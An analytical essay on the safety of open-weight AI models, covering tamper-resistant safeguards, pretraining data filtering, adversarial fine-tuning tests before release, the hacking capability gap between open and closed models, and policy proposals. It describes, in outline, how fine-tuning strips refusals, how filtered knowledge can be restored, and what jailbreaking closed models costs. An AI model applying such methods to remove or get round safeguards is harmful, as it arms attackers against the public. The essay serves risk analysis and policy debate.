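Some researchers have tried to build refusals that fine-tuning cannot remove. The best-known method, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). During training, software repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model to be harmful and measuring how well this worked. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. In the researchers' tests, the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

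*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and another method. Small changes to the test, such as a different random starting point or different fine-tuning settings, often defeated the protection. Qi, Wei and colleagues concluded that even testing such defences is very difficult and that published results can easily make them look more durable than they are.

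A defence that depends on chance is seriously weak when model weights are public, because attackers can try again. Suppose a defence fails in only one fine-tuning run out of ten. If the runs are independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success after ten runs and a 96% chance after 30. Attackers make these attempts on their own hardware, so no developer sees the failures or bans the people responsible. An attacker who succeeds can then publish the modified model, and others can use it without repeating the effort.

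A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the pre-training text for suspicious terms, used a classifier to review the documents that contained them, and removed the hazardous ones. They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous topics and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

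The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards had been added after pre-training.

An attacker would find it harder to collect 300 million tokens of relevant and accurate text than to get the computing power to train on them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so the whole run would need about 1.2 × 10^19 calculations, or a little over a day on a single A100 chip. Collecting the text takes expertise that the attacker may have hoped to get from the model.

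The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers included it in the prompt, so an attacker who connects such a model to a search engine may recover some of what the developer removed. The tests also used small models and questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, so they do not show how a much larger model would behave.

Filtering pre-training data suits biology better than hacking. A model can write software and answer most medical questions without knowing how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as repairing it. A model can also learn to hack through practice, and filtering would not remove what it learned that way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to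 find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments.

Other researchers try to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a network, so the developer can delete that part before publishing the rest. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after an earlier unlearning method. Amodei mentions more recent work by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. If this works at full scale, a company could keep the complete model for approved users and publish the reduced one.

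In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge the criticism that current safeguards either weaken useful abilities or fail against determined attackers. They think it is far too early to give up on these safeguards and want developers of open models to invest more in them. That seems right for biology, where even partial protection could put the knowledge out of reach of people without training, but no published method comes close to providing such protection for hacking.

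### Testing the worst version before release

If a developer can't prevent people from retraining its model, it can at least find out before release how dangerous a retrained version would be. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises in which it had to break into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the trained models with existing open and closed models.

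The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the model.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it by playing the attacker, which is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses. OpenAI assumed that people would publish versions that don't refuse, and Özcan and colleagues note that hundreds have since appeared. But the test was only as good as OpenAI's attempt at an attack. Although the company had more money and expertise than most criminals, it had to stop testing before the release. Attackers can use better tools and training methods as they appear, for as long as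 copies of the model exist.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests, so outsiders could not check whether those models were just as safe to release.

Judging new models against those already public is a problem even if every company tests honestly. Suppose a developer may publish any model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the best one already public. Each release looks acceptable, but after 20 releases at that limit, the best public model is about 2.7 times as dangerous as at the start. A fixed limit would eventually stop this increase, but a relative one would not, because it rises with each release.

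### How far open models are behind

The danger from an open release also depends on how long defenders have had models of the same ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months in general abilities. For hacking, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

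AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that ranged from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In the second, models attacked whole simulated networks. The longest of these tests that AISI describes has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. None of the simulated networks had defenders who could respond to the attack.

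Open models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' list prices, one run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A low price helps defenders too, but it lets an attacker afford many failed attempts.

A gap of months between a closed model and a comparable open one helps defenders only if they can act within it. Suppose a company needs six months to replace its most vulnerable systems and starts as soon as a closed model shows they are at risk. If the gap is ten months, the company finishes four months early, but if it is four months, the company spends two months exposed to anyone who has the open model.

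AISI warned that its results do not predict how quickly open models will match the large advance that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. At first, open models seemed unlikely to match it very quickly. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on any of 41 browser vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

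GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in August. In Anthropic's tests on browser vulnerabilities, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview in 6, and Kimi K3 in none.

By then, the best closed models had advanced further. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. CAISI's parent agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American models.

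### Working out the marginal risk of a release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to organise evidence about marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. The analyst first specifies who would attack whom, and how, then estimates the risk without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The next steps are to look for evidence of what open models add, assess how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, they found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk.

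There is more evidence now, at least for hacking. Some criminal groups with moderate technical skill already want to break into medium-sized companies through flaws in their software. They can buy stolen passwords, hire specialists or use older open models, so a new model does not create the threat. The companies' defences include software updates, network monitoring and backups, which work well if firms maintain them.

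GLM-5.3 would give the group skill that it might otherwise have had to pay for. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known browser flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40. A company that had installed the updates for those flaws would probably have been safe, so the added risk falls mainly on companies that update slowly. That risk grows as the first attacks come sooner after a flaw is announced.

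Defenders can use the same model to find flaws in their own software, and some started looking before its release. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview months before GLM-5.3 came out, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent flaws, but not to get the fixes to every small company.

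The main assumption in this analysis is that success in simulations carries over to real networks. Real networks have defenders and alarms, which AISI's tests leave out, so the tests may overstate the danger. They may also understate it, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

### Why the safeguards of closed models matter

The marginal risk also depends on how easily attackers can already get the same help from a closed model. Suppose 600 criminals would use a model as capable as Mythos Preview and could obtain and run an open version. If closed models of that ability are easy to jailbreak, 550 of the criminals may already be using one, so publishing the weights would help 50 more. If closed safeguards stop all but ten of them, publishing the weights would help 590 more.

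The first case changes if the closed model's developers later repair its safeguards. The 550 would lose access to its help but could switch to the open model, whose safeguards nobody can repair once the weights are public. A calculation on release day would count only 50 people as added risk, but the weights would eventually be the only source of help for almost all 600. A jailbreak of a closed model is therefore a poor reason to treat an open release as harmless, unless the closed model's developers are unlikely to fix it.

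FAR.AI found both weak and strong safeguards. It could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58 but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If Grok 4.5 could hack as well as GLM-5.3, publishing GLM-5.3 would have added little risk at first. FAR.AI did not measure hacking ability, so we can't tell from its tests whether Grok 4.5 could.

The second case seems closer for GLM-5.3. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, so most criminals could not have used it even with a working jailbreak. GPT-5.5 was more widely available, but AISI's experts needed six hours and special access to break its safeguards. Some skilled attackers probably had comparable help before August, but GLM-5.3 made it available to many others.

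OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, apparently agreed that the change was significant. On 17 August, he warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the letter in support of open weights a few weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, since the letter's signatories also acknowledged risks, but it is hard to support open weights in general without deciding which models are too dangerous to publish.

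The same reasoning is more worrying for biology. If a closed model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen and its safeguards held, publishing an equally capable model would remove the main obstacle. Defenders could not issue a patch, and a vaccine would take far longer to develop than a gap of four to seven months. AISI cautions that its measurements cover only hacking, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

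### Bans, mandatory tests and waiting

American officials began to consider restrictions in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation.

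Amodei objects to banning American companies from using open-weight models because a ban would not affect the people he worries about. As he wrote for Anthropic, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disagrees with the July letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology, and wants to settle the question for each model through the mandatory tests he proposes. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

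His proposal doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. A closed model that gives dangerous help might pass after its developer adds better filters. An open-weight model can't rely on filters, so its developer would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. A strict test would in effect ban publishing the weights of the most capable models, but the ban would be based on evidence about each model.

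In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander criticizes Anthropic's support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" as ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By the end of September, Anthropic was reporting such abilities in GLM-5.3.

Alexander is worried about superintelligent AI, but he is neutral on open weights. He thinks a rogue open model would be a limited threat as long as closed models stay about six months ahead and are under control, because the closed models' developers would have time to warn people and prepare. He finds misuse more troubling, but expects governments to act after the first serious incident. He would rather save political influence for dangers that give no warning than use it now to campaign for a ban. He also values open weights because they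 are the only way for people to own an AI system instead of using one on a company's terms.

Alexander's argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. A wave of expensive break-ins would be harmful but survivable, and it would probably get a government's attention. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no minor attack before a catastrophic one. But he thinks it more likely that better tools would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, so a small one would come first.

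A ban after an attack would not remove the models already in circulation, so waiting for one means assuming that none of those models makes a much worse attack possible. The shorter the time between a warning and the next large advance, the riskier this assumption becomes.

Özcan and colleagues want release rules in place before an incident, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Developers could freely publish models below a set capability threshold but would have to add safeguards to those above it, and in high-risk fields only verified users might get the weights of these more capable models. The rules would be combined with protections outside AI, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

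Giving weights only to verified users would be hard to sustain, because a single leak would make the model public. If 200 organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. Having verified users access the model through the developer's servers avoids this problem, but then the users no longer control the model.

Supporters of open weights reply that rules in one country do not bind developers in another. According to *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers now make highly capable models and release them with open weights. Restrictions at home can also help foreign competitors. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5. Customers who had lost access to Claude Fable 5 could switch to GLM-5.2.

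The argument that other developers will release similar models anyway is convincing against a ban in a single country on models that others already match. It is weaker when one developer's model is well ahead of all other open models, because that developer's decision determines when the model's abilities become public. If the next developer would take six months to catch up, withholding the weights gives defenders six more months.

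International testing would have a wider effect. Amodei accepts that it would need the Chinese government's cooperation, which he thinks may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. Some outside testing of Chinese models already takes place. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out before the weights did. Offering the service first gives outsiders a chance to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still withhold the weights, but Moonshot didn't need approval from the UK or US government to publish them.
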